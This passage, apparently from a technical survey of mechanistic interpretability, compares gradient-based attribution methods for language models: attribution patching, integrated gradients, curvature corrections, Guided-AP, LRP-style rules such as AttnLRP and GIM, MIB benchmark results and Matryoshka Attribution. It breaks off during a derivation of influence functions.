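What this score measures depends on what the rest of the model does as $t$ changes. If only one component moves along the path and later layers respond, the score equals the effect of patching that component, but takes more computation to get. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, calculate that using ten points for each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 days on one GPU for a whole task. Patching the same heads takes 1,024 forward passes and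 has no approximation error.

The faster version changes all components at once. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced it for the edges of a circuit as edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), the method blends the input embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts in several proportions and runs the model on each blend. It then averages the gradient at each component over these runs and multiplies the average by the difference in activation between the two prompts. With $m$ blends, it takes about $m$ times as long as ordinary edge attribution patching, however many components there are. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) uses five blends, as *Have Faith in Faithfulness* recommends.

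A path also makes the Kullback–Leibler divergence usable as a target. Syed and colleagues had to avoid it because its gradient is zero on the clean run, but the gradient is generally nonzero at the other points on the path. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* favours this target because researchers can apply it to any task without choosing a right and a wrong answer.

Moving all the activations at once changes what the scores mean. In the earlier example of the two-unit logit $z = 2h_1 + h_1h_2$, with $h_1 = 3$ and $h_2 = 0.5$, the plain scores of 7.5 and 1.5 equal the effects of removing each unit alone. Along a joint path from zero, the average gradients of 2.25 and 1.5 give scores of 6.75 and 0.75. Unlike the plain scores, these add up to 7.5, the effect of removing both units, because the path divides the interaction term of 1.5 equally between them. However, they no longer equal the effects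 of removing each unit alone.

In EAP-IG, even the total is only approximate. The formula multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the starting and ending activations, but activations in later layers generally don't move in a straight line between those points when we blend the embeddings evenly.

### Adding curvature

Zhang and Wang return to the second-order term. If patching changes a component's activation by $\delta$, they write the effect on the target as

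$$\Delta = \delta \cdot \frac{\partial z}{\partial h} + \tfrac12\, \delta^{\top} H \delta + \Phi$$

where $H$ is the Hessian with respect to the activation and $\Phi$ is a remainder. The last two terms are the error of the linear estimate. Here $H$ stands at the activation the model actually has, not at an unknown point along the line as in the formula of Zhao and colleagues, so we can compute it. If the Hessian changes by at most $L_3$ per unit of distance along the way, the remainder is at most $L_3 \lVert\delta\rVert^3/6$. For small changes, halving $\delta$ thus divides the error of the linear estimate by about four and the error of the corrected estimate by about eight.

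For a stream vector of 4,096 numbers, $H$ has almost 17 million entries, but the correction doesn't need them individually. The trick is to compute the Hessian-vector product $H\delta$ directly:

1. Run a backward pass to get the gradient $g$, and keep the record of how the software computed it.
2. Take the dot product $g \cdot \delta$, which is a single number.
3. Run a second backward pass from that number. Its gradient with respect to the activation is $H\delta$.
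4. Take the dot product of $H\delta$ with $\delta$, halve it, and add it to the linear estimate.

On Pythia-410M this raised the time per prompt from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds. (Influence functions rely on the same trick, but their Hessian contains derivatives with respect to the parameters.)

As the sigmoid showed, a single correction can fall far short when the change is large. The multi-step version divides $\delta$ into $K$ equal steps and computes a new gradient $g_k$ and Hessian $H_k$ at the start of each:

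$$\hat\Delta_K = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left( g_k \cdot \frac{\delta}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\, \delta^{\top} H_k\, \delta \right)$$

The error bound then shrinks in proportion to $1/K^2$. On the sigmoid, where the true effect is 4.98, one step gives 0.59 and five steps give 4.88.

The cost depends on whether one calculation can correct many components. A separate Hessian-vector product for each head would take more computation than patching the head. Zhang and Wang describe a cheaper procedure, in which $\delta$ contains the changes to all components and each component takes its own part of the product. But the part belonging to component $i$ is then

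$$\tfrac12\, \delta_i \cdot \sum_j H_{ij}\, \delta_j$$

which includes its interactions with every other component, whereas the correction for patching it alone is $\tfrac12\,\delta_i \cdot H_{ii}\,\delta_i$. In the two-unit example, the shared calculation changes the correct scores of 7.5 and 1.5 to 6.75 and 0.75, as the joint path did.

These interactions can be much larger than a component's own curvature. In an October 2026 follow-up, Zhang and colleagues compared the two for the attention heads of Qwen3-8B. The combined size of a head's interaction terms was typically 5.8 times that of its own curvature term when they considered 32 heads, and 77 times when they considered all 1,152.

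### How much curvature helps

Zhang and Wang tested five model families, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Gemma 2 with 9 billion. The tasks were choosing the right name, completing a year with a larger number, and completing a factual statement. The corrupted prompt swapped names in the name task and had a random token in one position in the other two. The target was the log-probability of the correct token.

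The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of measured effects. The last column uses ten-point integrated gradients, moving one head at a time.

| Model and task | Linear estimate | One curvature step | Five curvature steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
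| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | too costly |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| GPT-2 Small, years | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 | too costly |

Five steps remove most of the error on the name task in GPT-2 and Llama. In Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubles the error. Zhang and Wang attribute this to activation changes so large that the curvature at the starting point makes the estimate overshoot. More steps remove the added error, but the result is only slightly better than the plain linear estimate. No method helps much on factual statements.

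Some of the remaining error is hard to attribute to curvature. Integrated gradients along a single head's path should approach the measured effect as the number of points grows. But on Pythia's name task, the error was 17.26 percent with 10 points and 18.47 percent with 35, and in Gemma-2-2B it was still above 40 percent on facts. A mismatch between what the estimates and the interventions measured seems a more likely cause than coarse steps. If so, the table understates how much the corrections can reduce the error.

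A curvature correction can change which attention heads a circuit includes. On the name task, patching head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 (L4H11) gives an effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads. The linear estimate is 0.174, which ranks the head 27th, and one curvature step raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. L4H11 was the only one of the top 20 heads by measured effect that the linear estimate left out of its top 20, and the correction brought it in. The agreement between the full estimated and measured rankings hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.568 before the correction and 0.567 after it.

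The error also depends on the type of component. In Pythia-410M, the median relative error of the linear estimate was 4.1 percent for attention heads and 45.4 percent for whole residual stream vectors, which supports Nanda's warning about large components. One curvature step reduced these errors to 1.1 and 13.6 percent. For neurons, the median error was 35.2 percent when the researchers patched the neuron's input, before the nonlinear function, and 4.3 percent when they patched its output.

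This difference between a neuron's input and output bears on Zhang and Wang's main explanation. They argue that the error comes mostly from the network after the component, and that corrections based on a component's own nonlinearity cannot work. Their evidence is that the target's curvature was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's nonlinear function, with almost no correlation between the two. But if $u$ is the neuron's input and $n = f(u)$ its output, the chain rule gives

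$$\frac{d^2 z}{du^2} = \frac{d^2 z}{dn^2}\, f'(u)^2 + \frac{dz}{dn}\, f''(u)$$

The local correction they tested uses $f''(u)$ without the factor $dz/dn$, so we would expect a poor match. Scoring the neuron's output instead of its input avoids about 90 percent of the error, which suggests that most of the error does arise in the neuron's own function. Kramár and colleagues had scored neurons at the output for this reason. Zhang and Wang's explanation is more convincing for attention heads, because a head's output enters the residual stream through a linear step, so all the curvature must come later.

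Zhang and Wang also compared their correction with the two fixes of Kramár and colleagues. On Pythia-410M the fixes reduced the error from 4.4 to 2.9 percent for attention heads and from 35.2 to 33.8 percent for neuron inputs, while one curvature step reduced it to 1.0 and 11.7 percent. However, they wrote their own version of the fixes, and their description of it differs from the original. It makes the softmax linear where Kramár and colleagues recompute it exactly, and it drops gradients from individual components rather than whole layers. They also scored the heads' outputs, whereas the original attention fix applies to queries and keys. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the original method. (GIM, another method in the comparison, changes the gradient rules inside the network, and the next section covers it.)

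### Flagging unreliable scores

If most scores are accurate, we can save computation by correcting only the doubtful ones. Zhang and Wang flag these with a reliability score, which is the size of the curvature correction relative to the linear estimate $\hat\Delta$:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

Despite the measure's name, a high value means the estimate is unreliable. They tested it on 3,600 heads and neurons of Pythia-410M, counting an estimate as wrong if its relative error exceeded 50 percent. A threshold of 0.3 caught 89 percent of the wrong estimates, but it flagged 40 percent of all components, and only 36 percent of the flagged estimates were wrong. A low value is therefore fairly good evidence that an estimate is usable, but a high value is only a reason to check it.

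The best threshold depends on the model and the task. On GPT-2's name task, correcting only the components above 0.1 gave 97 percent of the benefit of correcting all of them, with 28 percent of the computation. In another test, on Pythia-410M, only 7 percent of components exceeded a threshold of 0.3. Correcting those reduced the median error by 10.1 percent, a small fraction of the reduction from correcting every component.

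The reliability score also predicts the size of an error poorly, because it uses the same starting point as the estimate. L4H11 has a score of 1.32, but its actual error is 3.4 times the linear estimate. For the sigmoid, the score is 3.0 and the actual error is almost 33 times the estimate. In the extreme case of a ReLU unit with negative input, the slope and curvature are both zero, so the linear estimate and the correction are also zero, even if the patch would switch the unit on. By convention, Zhang and Wang flag every estimate of exactly zero, but recovering the missing effect then requires a path or an actual patch.

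### Learning from a few exact measurements

The follow-up by Zhang and colleagues uses no curvature at all in its main method, Guided-AP. It patches a small number of components and uses the errors it finds to correct the others. This works on a single prompt because the errors of many components tend to have the same sign. In Gemma-2-9B, where each layer has 14,336 neurons, the procedure uses 256 patches per layer:

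1. Compute the linear estimate for every neuron, rank the neurons by its absolute value, and divide the ranking into eight equal groups.
2. Patch eight randomly chosen neurons from each group, 64 in total, and find the median error of their estimates.
3. Patch the 192 other neurons with the largest estimates.
4. Use the measured effects for the 256 patched neurons, and add the median error to the estimates of all the rest.

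Zhang and colleagues compared this correction with spending the same time patching the neurons with the largest estimates. The correction's average error was 17 percent lower on the name task, 26 percent lower on factual statements, and 20 percent lower on matching verbs to their subjects. The random sample in step 2 is essential, because the neurons with the largest estimates are not typical of the rest. When they took the median error from those neurons instead, the error on the name task almost doubled.

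The follow-up also compares Guided-AP with curvature and path corrections. The table shows the results for the name task on a subset of the prompts, with error as a share of the total size of all effects.

| Method | Error (%) | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear estimate | 1.474 | 0.29 |
| Patching the largest estimates | 1.292 | 2.61 |
| One curvature step for 256 neurons | 1.321 | 18.69 |
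| Five curvature steps for 256 neurons | 1.313 | 169.23 |
| Eight-point integrated gradients for 256 neurons | 1.313 | 147.10 |
| Guided-AP | 0.952 | 2.69 |
| Patching every neuron | 0 | 125.24 |

On all three tasks, five curvature steps for 256 neurons took longer than patching all 14,336. The curvature and path methods also left the other 14,080 estimates unchanged, so most of the error would have remained even if they had corrected the chosen neurons perfectly. Guided-AP improves those remaining estimates, but this matters little to someone who only wants to find the most important neurons, because both Guided-AP and patching the neurons with the largest estimates found the ten neurons with the largest effects almost every time.

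A related procedure corrects the linear estimate of a component's average effect over many prompts. Zhang and colleagues patched some of the attention heads of two Qwen models on a set of calibration prompts and calculated the average error of each head's linear estimate. They then added this error to the head's average linear estimate on new prompts, without further patching. For factual statements, this reduced the error of the averages by 75 to 79 percent. Across the tasks, averaging the measured effects gave 5.8 to 14.9 times as much error as this correction, because each head had only a few measurements and the effects varied more than the linear estimate's errors did.

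On the name task in Qwen2.5-7B, however, the correction made the averages 52 percent worse. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice its size. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the errors they measured were unrepresentative because they had chosen which heads to patch on each prompt by the size of their estimates. Even where the correction works, they project that it takes about 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much computation as calibration uses. For an analysis of 100 prompts, patching the heads with the largest estimates was better in every setting they tested.

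## Changing the gradient rules inside the network, and how the variants compare

The corrections in the previous section keep the network's true derivatives and use extra computation to reduce the error. Other methods still run one backward pass and multiply each activation by the result, but they replace the true derivative with another number at a few steps (normalisation, attention, activation functions and products of two signals). The altered scores take about as much computation as plain ones and do much better on some tests. They do worse on others, mainly because they estimate a component's share of a joint effect, while plain scores estimate the effect of changing that component alone.

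### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Most of the altered rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which researchers introduced in 2015 to explain image classifiers. LRP treats the output's value as a quantity of relevance and divides it among the units of each layer in turn, working backwards. Suppose unit $j$ adds up its weighted inputs, $z_j = \sum_i w_{ji}x_i$, and outputs $f(z_j)$. Under the basic rule, each input's share of the unit's relevance $R_j$ is the same as its share of $z_j$:

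$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}\,x_i}{z_j}\,R_j$$

If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a unit with relevance 8, they receive 6 and 2.

The formula contains no derivative, but LXT's *How does the Input*Gradient Framework work?*, part of the documentation of a software library for LRP, shows that it is gradient times input with one change. Write the unit's relevance as its output times some multiplier, $R_j = f(z_j)\,g_j$. Then

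$$R_i = x_i \sum_j w_{ji}\,\frac{f(z_j)}{z_j}\,g_j$$

An ordinary backward pass computes the same sum with the derivative $f'(z_j)$ in place of the ratio $f(z_j)/z_j$. For a ReLU unit the two are equal, since both are 1 when $z_j$ is positive and 0 when it is negative. In a ReLU network, the basic rule therefore gives exactly gradient times input, as long as $z_j$ includes any biases. LRP variants that favour positive contributions don't reduce to gradient times input.

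Most current language models use smooth activation functions, for which the ratio of output to input differs from the derivative. Llama uses SiLU, defined as $x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. At $x = 2$, SiLU outputs 1.76. The derivative is 1.09, which gives a plain score of 2.18, while the ratio is 0.88, which gives exactly 1.76. At $x = -1.28$ the derivative is zero, so the plain score is zero, even though setting $x$ to zero would change the output from −0.28 to 0. The ratio gives the correct score of −0.28. For any function that is zero at zero, the ratio is the average slope between zero and $x$, so the rule applies integrated gradients to each unit separately, without any extra passes.

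### The rules for a transformer

AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) and RelP, or relevance patching (Jafari et al., 2025), extend this approach to the rest of the transformer. They leave the forward pass unchanged, but in the backward pass they treat certain quantities as constants or halve the gradient. The table gives the rules as Arora et al. list them and includes GIM, a newer method described below.

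| Step | RelP | AttnLRP | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Standard deviation held constant | Standard deviation held constant | Standard deviation held constant |
| Activation function | Ratio | Ratio | True derivative |
| Product inside a gated MLP | Halved | Halved | Halved |
| Attention weight times value | Weight held constant | Halved | Halved |
| Query times key | No gradient | Halved | Halved |
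| Softmax | No gradient | True derivative | Derivative of a flattened softmax |

Holding the standard deviation constant removes the competition between components that makes the plain scores of a normalised transformer sum to zero. RelP also holds the attention weights constant, as the conserving rules of Ali and colleagues do, so no gradient reaches the queries and keys. If a component's only effect is to influence which position a later head attends to, RelP gives it a score of zero, however important it is. AttnLRP still passes gradients to the queries and keys.

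Once the rules are in place, a user can compute activation times gradient at any layer with the usual code. LXT's *Latent Feature Attribution* does this for the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B on the prompt "I have 5 cats and 3 dogs. My cats love to play with my", which the model completes with "dogs". In the early layers, the positions of "cats", "dogs" and the beginning-of-text token all have noticeable relevance scores, and the final "my" has the highest. In later layers, nearly all the relevance is at the final "my".

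LXT interprets this as a sign that the model's answer is settled. But part of the pattern is unavoidable, because only the last position's output from the top layer is used to compute the logit. The code also divides each layer's scores by the largest one in that layer, so the heatmap can't show whether scores are larger in one layer than in another.

### Double counting in products

Llama and many other recent models use a gated MLP. For each neuron it computes two numbers from the stream, applies SiLU to one of them (the gate), and multiplies the result by the other (the content). Take a stream of one number, $x = 2$, with a gate of $\text{SiLU}(x) = 1.762$ and a content of $3x = 6$. The neuron's activation is $1.762 \times 6 = 10.57$, and setting $x$ to zero removes all of it. The score for $x$ depends on the rules:

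- With true derivatives it is $2 \times (1.091 \times 6 + 1.762 \times 3) = 23.66$.
- With the ratio for SiLU it is $2 \times (0.881 \times 6 + 1.762 \times 3) = 21.14$.
- With the ratio and halving it is $10.57$.

The product rule adds the effect of $x$ through the gate, with the content held fixed, to its effect through the content, with the gate held fixed. Each effect equals the neuron's whole activation, because the product is zero when either factor is zero. Since $x$ feeds both factors, the sum counts the activation twice, and halving it corrects this.

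Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, make the same argument for attention. If an input of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, their product is 180, but the plain gradient-times-activation score is 360.

Halving understates the effect of removing one component when the two factors come from different components. If one component supplies the gate and another supplies the content, removing either one eliminates the whole 10.57. The ratio rule alone gives each the correct score of 10.57. Halving gives each 5.28, and these scores add up to the effect of removing both. The joint path in the previous section divided interactions in the same way, and halving the product in the toy logit $2h_1 + h_1h_2$ gives the same scores as that path, 6.75 and 0.75.

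Halving is also exact only when the baseline is zero. In the example of Edin and colleagues, the product is $20X^2$, where $X$ is the input. If $X$ is 3 on one prompt and 2 on the other, patching lowers the product from 180 to 80, a drop of 100. The plain estimate is 120, and the halved estimate is 60. As the two prompts become more similar, the plain estimate approaches the true effect, while the halved one approaches half of it. Halving can also change the ranking, because most effects reach the logit along several routes and only some of these pass through products, so the scores don't all shrink by the same factor.

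### GIM and redundant attention

GIM (gradient interaction modifications) combines frozen normalisation and halved products with a new softmax rule, which addresses what Edin and colleagues call attention self-repair. Suppose a head gives two positions that hold the same information a weight of 0.5 each. If we lower one position's match score (the product of query and key), the softmax moves its weight to the other, and the head's output stays the same. The output changes only if we lower both scores, so the positions are important only together.

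The gradient has the same blind spot. Let $q_j$ be the match score of position $j$, $a_j$ its attention weight, and $g_j$ the derivative of the logit with respect to that weight. Then

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial q_j} = a_j \sum_{k \neq j} a_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

If all the positions with substantial weight have similar values of $g$, every term is small, because either $a_k$ or the difference is close to zero. Raising $q_j$ then moves weight to position $j$ mostly from positions with similar values of $g$.

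This redundant case differs from the saturated attention that Kramár and colleagues corrected, where changing one query or key has a large effect that the gradient misses. When scores are redundant, changing one has almost no effect, so recomputing the softmax exactly would give the same answer as the gradient. GIM instead tries to estimate what would happen if several scores changed together.

The backward pass divides the match scores by a temperature of 2 before differentiating the softmax, which makes the weights more even. The forward pass still uses the original weights. For example, if the weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, and the values of $g$ are 1, 1 and 0, the ordinary gradient for the first score is $0.495 \times 0.01 \approx 0.005$. After flattening, the weights are about 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066, and the gradient rises to $0.467 \times 0.066 / 2 \approx 0.015$. It rises because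 the third position, whose value of $g$ differs from the other two, now has more weight.

Edin and colleagues justify giving credit to redundant scores with an analogy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. If two soldiers fire at a prisoner and either shot would kill, both are responsible, even though stopping one of them would not save the prisoner. Edin and colleagues would not extend this reasoning to backup components that start working only after an ablation, since those contributed nothing to the original prediction. They chose the temperature technique by experiment rather than deriving it from this argument.

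Edin and colleagues found redundant attention of this kind in every model they examined. They also tested whether GIM identifies the words that matter in a prompt by removing the highest-scoring words and measuring how far the model's confidence fell. On a fact-checking dataset with Llama-3.2 1B, the score was 0.39 for gradient times input, 0.60 for AttnLRP and 0.62 for GIM. With Qwen-2.5 1.5B, GIM scored lower than AttnLRP, 0.51 against 0.61.

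Most of the gain came from frozen normalisation and halving, which worked far better together than separately. The softmax rule helped further in most models but sometimes hurt in Qwen-2.5 1.5B. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show that counteracting self-repair is the reason the rule helps, since the temperature also changes the backward pass in other ways.

### Accuracy for single attention heads

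Zhang and Wang, whose curvature correction the previous section covered, also compared GIM's estimates with measured patching effects, one head at a time. GIM was significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. For the five heads with the largest effects in GPT-2 on the name task, GIM raised the average error from 18 to 55 percent of the range of effects. The error rose from 20 to 31 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 61 to 90 percent in Gemma-2-9B on factual statements. The exception was GPT-2 on the year task, where GIM reduced the error by 2.7 percentage points but was still worse at finding the most important heads.

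Zhang and Wang explain that GIM aims for faithfulness of whole circuits rather than accuracy for each component. Its rules support this explanation. Patching one head causes the normalisation to rescale the other components and the softmax to move weight to redundant positions. GIM deliberately leaves out or reduces both responses. Halving widens the mismatch with patching, because it underestimates the effect of a small change that passes through a product. The plain score, or a correction to it, is therefore the better choice for predicting the result of patching one head. Finding out whether GIM is better for choosing a circuit requires a different test.

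### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare methods on equal terms. One of its two tracks tests how well a method locates circuits. The tasks are choosing the right name, addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about a short text, and school science questions. The benchmark pairs these tasks with GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B in 12 combinations.

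A method ranks all the components or edges. The evaluation keeps the top 0.1 percent and replaces everything else with its value on a counterfactual prompt, then repeats this with larger fractions up to 100 percent. For each fraction, it measures the logit of the right answer minus that of the counterfactual answer. Faithfulness is this difference, rescaled so that replacing everything scores 0 and the full model scores 1. The main metric, CPR, is the area under the curve of faithfulness against the fraction kept.

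Faithfulness can exceed 1, because a circuit that leaves out components opposing the right answer favours that answer more strongly than the full model does. A high CPR therefore doesn't mean that the circuit behaves like the model, and MIB has a second metric for how closely the two match. Arora and colleagues also point out that large circuits dominate the area. The range from half the components to all of them makes up half the horizontal axis, so a random ranking gets a CPR of about 0.25 just because faithfulness reaches 1 when all components are included.

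They add a metric called compactness, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit prefers the right answer, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. The logarithmic scale gives small circuits much more weight.

The table shows the averages that Arora and colleagues obtained for rankings of attention heads and whole MLPs on MIB's validation prompts. The last row is their own method, Matryoshka Attribution.

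| Method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| RelP | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| RelP with gradients through queries and keys | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 points | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 points | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| GIM | 1.31 | 0.42 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| Activation patching, denoising | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Activation patching, noising | 1.15 | 0.41 |
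| Matryoshka Attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 |

The plain score does badly. In seven of the 12 combinations its CPR is 0.32 or less, close to that of a random ranking. AttnLRP and GIM do about as well as ten-point integrated gradients but need only a tenth of the backward passes. Five points, the number that *Have Faith in Faithfulness* recommends for edges, are too few here. Restoring the gradient through queries and keys improves RelP a little, but AttnLRP, which also halves the products inside attention, improves on RelP much more.

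The activation patching rows matter most for the disagreement over GIM. Activation patching measures exactly what changing each component alone does, yet GIM, AttnLRP and ten-point integrated gradients all have a higher CPR. Denoising is no better than chance, presumably because restoring one component usually has no effect until others are restored too. Ranking components by accurate measurements of their individual effects is evidently not the best way to find those that work well as a group. GIM can therefore do worse than attribution patching in Zhang and Wang's tests and much better than it on MIB without either result being wrong.

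Whether the plain score fails also depends on the size of the components being ranked. Arora and colleagues compared the methods on eight further tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, four on subject-verb agreement and four on arithmetic. When they ranked single neurons, plain gradient times activation had an average CPR of 1.49, about the same as integrated gradients at 1.47, and AttnLRP had 1.63. When they ranked heads and whole MLPs on the four arithmetic tasks, the plain score had a CPR of only 0.14, slightly below a random ranking. On MIB, the plain score disagreed with the better methods about MLPs, not attention heads. This fits Nanda's warning that linear estimates are poor for large changes.

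Mueller and colleagues (2025) found that, for scoring edges, averaging gradients along a path beat plain attribution patching, and learned masks also did well. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, improved the results by taking the average, minimum or maximum of different methods' edge scores, and by using gradient scores as the starting point for a learned mask. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, reported that three teams entered eight methods in the competition, and also found that combining methods helped. Edin and colleagues then reported that edge attribution patching with GIM's backward pass gave the best results on MIB.

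### Matryoshka Attribution

In September 2026, Matryoshka Attribution ranked first on MIB's official leaderboard, which uses a secret test set. Its edge-level score was 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. It led on every combination of model and task, by 46 to 343 percent.

The method learns a ranking by gradient descent. Every component has a score $s$, which starts at zero, and a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on the score. Each training step works as follows.

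1. Pick a random budget $k$ between 1 and one less than the number of components, and a pair of prompts.
2. Set every gate to $\sigma(s + c)$, choosing the constant $c$ so that the gates add up to $k$.
3. Run the model with each component's output mixed with its value on the other prompt, in the proportion given by its gate.
4. Compute the loss, such as the negative of the logit difference, and run a backward pass.
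5. Change the scores so as to reduce the loss.

Because the budget varies, one set of scores has to work for circuits of every size. Each circuit contains all the smaller ones, and the name refers to this nesting. Earlier learned masks needed a separate penalty to keep the circuit small and a new training run for each size.

Arora and colleagues prove that the first step is a gradient-times-activation calculation. Let $I_H$ be component $H$'s activation minus its value on the other prompt, multiplied by the gradient, with everything computed in the partly patched run. The derivative of the loss with respect to the component's score is

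$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_H} = \sigma'_H\,\big(I_H - \bar I\,\big)$$

where $\sigma'_H$ is the slope of the sigmoid at $s_H + c$, and $\bar I$ is the average of $I$ over all components, weighted by these slopes. At the first step all the scores are zero, so every gate has the same value $t$, the fraction of components in the budget, and every slope is $t(1-t)$. The first update therefore ranks the components by $I_H$, which is attribution patching on a run where every output is a mixture.

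With plain gradient descent, averaged over random budgets, it ranks them by integrated gradients along a path that gives most weight to half-patched runs. But the Adam optimiser, with its usual settings, keeps little more than the sign of each $I_H - \bar I$ at the first step.

Later steps differ because the gates have moved. If two components are redundant and one already has a high score, its gate stays mostly open, and the other's gradient reflects how little it adds. Learning the gates accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Without it, the method had a CPR of 1.33 on heads and MLPs, about the same as integrated gradients. The full method had a CPR of 2.06, or 2.30 after ten times as many steps. It needed 500 backward passes per task on heads and MLPs, while activation patching took between 63,000 and 144,000 forward passes.

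The leaderboard margin probably overstates the method's practical advantage, because its training loss, the logit difference over random circuit sizes, is almost what CPR measures. For heads and MLPs, its compactness is only slightly better than that of ten-point integrated gradients. For edges on the validation prompts, its CPR was 6.59, against 1.56 for five-point integrated gradients, but its compactness was lower, at 0.83 against 0.93. Sampling small circuit sizes more often raised its compactness to 0.92 and lowered its CPR only to 6.29.

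The method also learns one ranking for a whole task, so it does little to explain why the model predicted "Rome" on a particular prompt. Arora and colleagues leave scores for individual prompts to future work. Gradient-based scores still take less computation for explaining a single prediction.

### An impossibility theorem

In 2024, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that any attribution method that is both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients, can do no better than random guessing at predicting how the output responds to changes near the current input. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus its value at the baseline (a property also called conservation). A method is linear if, when the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each component, every component gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

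A complete method can give an activation the same score whether a small increase in it would raise or lower the output. Let $f(h) = h^2$ and $g(h) = 6h - 2h^2$, with $h = 2$ and a baseline of zero. Both functions go from 0 to 4, so a complete method gives $h$ a score of 4 in both cases. But a small increase in $h$ raises $f$, whose slope is 4, and lowers $g$, whose slope is −2. With more components and more complicated functions, the scores can be equally uninformative about many other questions.

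The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every model. A complete and linear method may still work well on a particular language model, as integrated gradients does on MIB, but researchers have to establish this by experiment. The theorem also doesn't cover the plain gradient-times-activation score, which isn't complete. In the example, the plain scores are 8 for $f$ and −4 for $g$, so they show the direction of a small change. Neither score matches the effect of setting $h$ to zero, which lowers the output by 4 for both functions.

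Arora and colleagues give two reasons why the theorem doesn't apply to Matryoshka Attribution. The method is neither complete nor linear. Adding a constant to every score leaves all the gates unchanged, so the total of the scores is arbitrary, and a component on its own always keeps a score of zero. This alone shows little, because adding a constant to every integrated-gradients score would also make those scores incomplete without making their ranking any less informative.

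Their other reason, which they consider more important, is that Bilodeau and colleagues themselves recommend methods that directly optimise the task a user cares about, and Matryoshka Attribution lets the user choose the loss. Evidence then supports the ranking for that loss and for replacements with values from another prompt, but there is no guarantee that the ranking holds for other kinds of change, such as a small increase in one activation.

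## Influence functions: estimating the effect of a training example

The scores so far take the trained model as given. We can also ask which training examples led the model to predict "Rome". The direct test is to remove one example and train the model again, which is called leave-one-out retraining. Doing this for each of the millions of text sequences in a language model's training data is infeasible, so influence functions estimate the result.

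### One observation in an average

Statisticians studied this problem in the 1970s for much simpler estimates. Jaeckel's infinitesimal jackknife (1972) measured the uncertainty of an estimate by making tiny changes to the weights of the observations. Hampel's influence curve (1974) measured how much a single observation could change an estimate, which helped statisticians design estimates that a few bad observations could not ruin. Cook and Weisberg used the same idea in regression to find the data points that most affected a fitted line.

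Take the mean of 2, 4 and 9, which is 5. Each number has a weight of one third. If we give the 9 some extra weight $\epsilon$, the mean becomes

$$\theta(\epsilon) = \frac{5 + 9\epsilon}{1 + \epsilon}$$

The influence of the 9 is the derivative at $\epsilon = 0$, which is $9 - 5 = 4$. Removing the 9 takes away its weight of $\tfrac13$, so $\epsilon = -\tfrac13$ and the linear estimate of the new mean is $5 - \tfrac43 \approx 3.67$. The true mean of 2 and 4 is 3. The estimated drop is too small because removing the 9 also gives the other two numbers more weight, which the derivative doesn't account for. The error shrinks as the dataset grows. If the 9 were one of 1,000 numbers with a mean of 5, removing it would lower the mean by 0.004004, and the linear estimate would be 0.004.

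### Deriving the formula

Let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on training example $i$, and let $J(\theta)$ be the average loss over all $N$ examples. We give example $m$ extra weight $\epsilon$ and write $\theta(\epsilon)$ for the parameters that minimise $J(\theta) + \epsilon\,\ell_m(\theta)$.

1. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every small $\epsilon$
$$\nabla J(\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\,\nabla \ell_m(\theta(\epsilon)) = 0$$
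2. Differentiate this equation with respect to $\epsilon$. The first term changes only because the parameters move, which gives $H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}$, where $H$ is the Hessian of $J$ with respect to the parameters. The second term gives $\nabla\ell_m$, plus a part that vanishes at $\epsilon = 0$.
3. Solve for the movement of the parameters:
$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_m$$
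4. Apply the chain rule to get the influence on the target logit $z$:
$$\mathcal I(m) = \frac{dz}{d\epsilon} = -\,\nabla_\theta z^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_m$$

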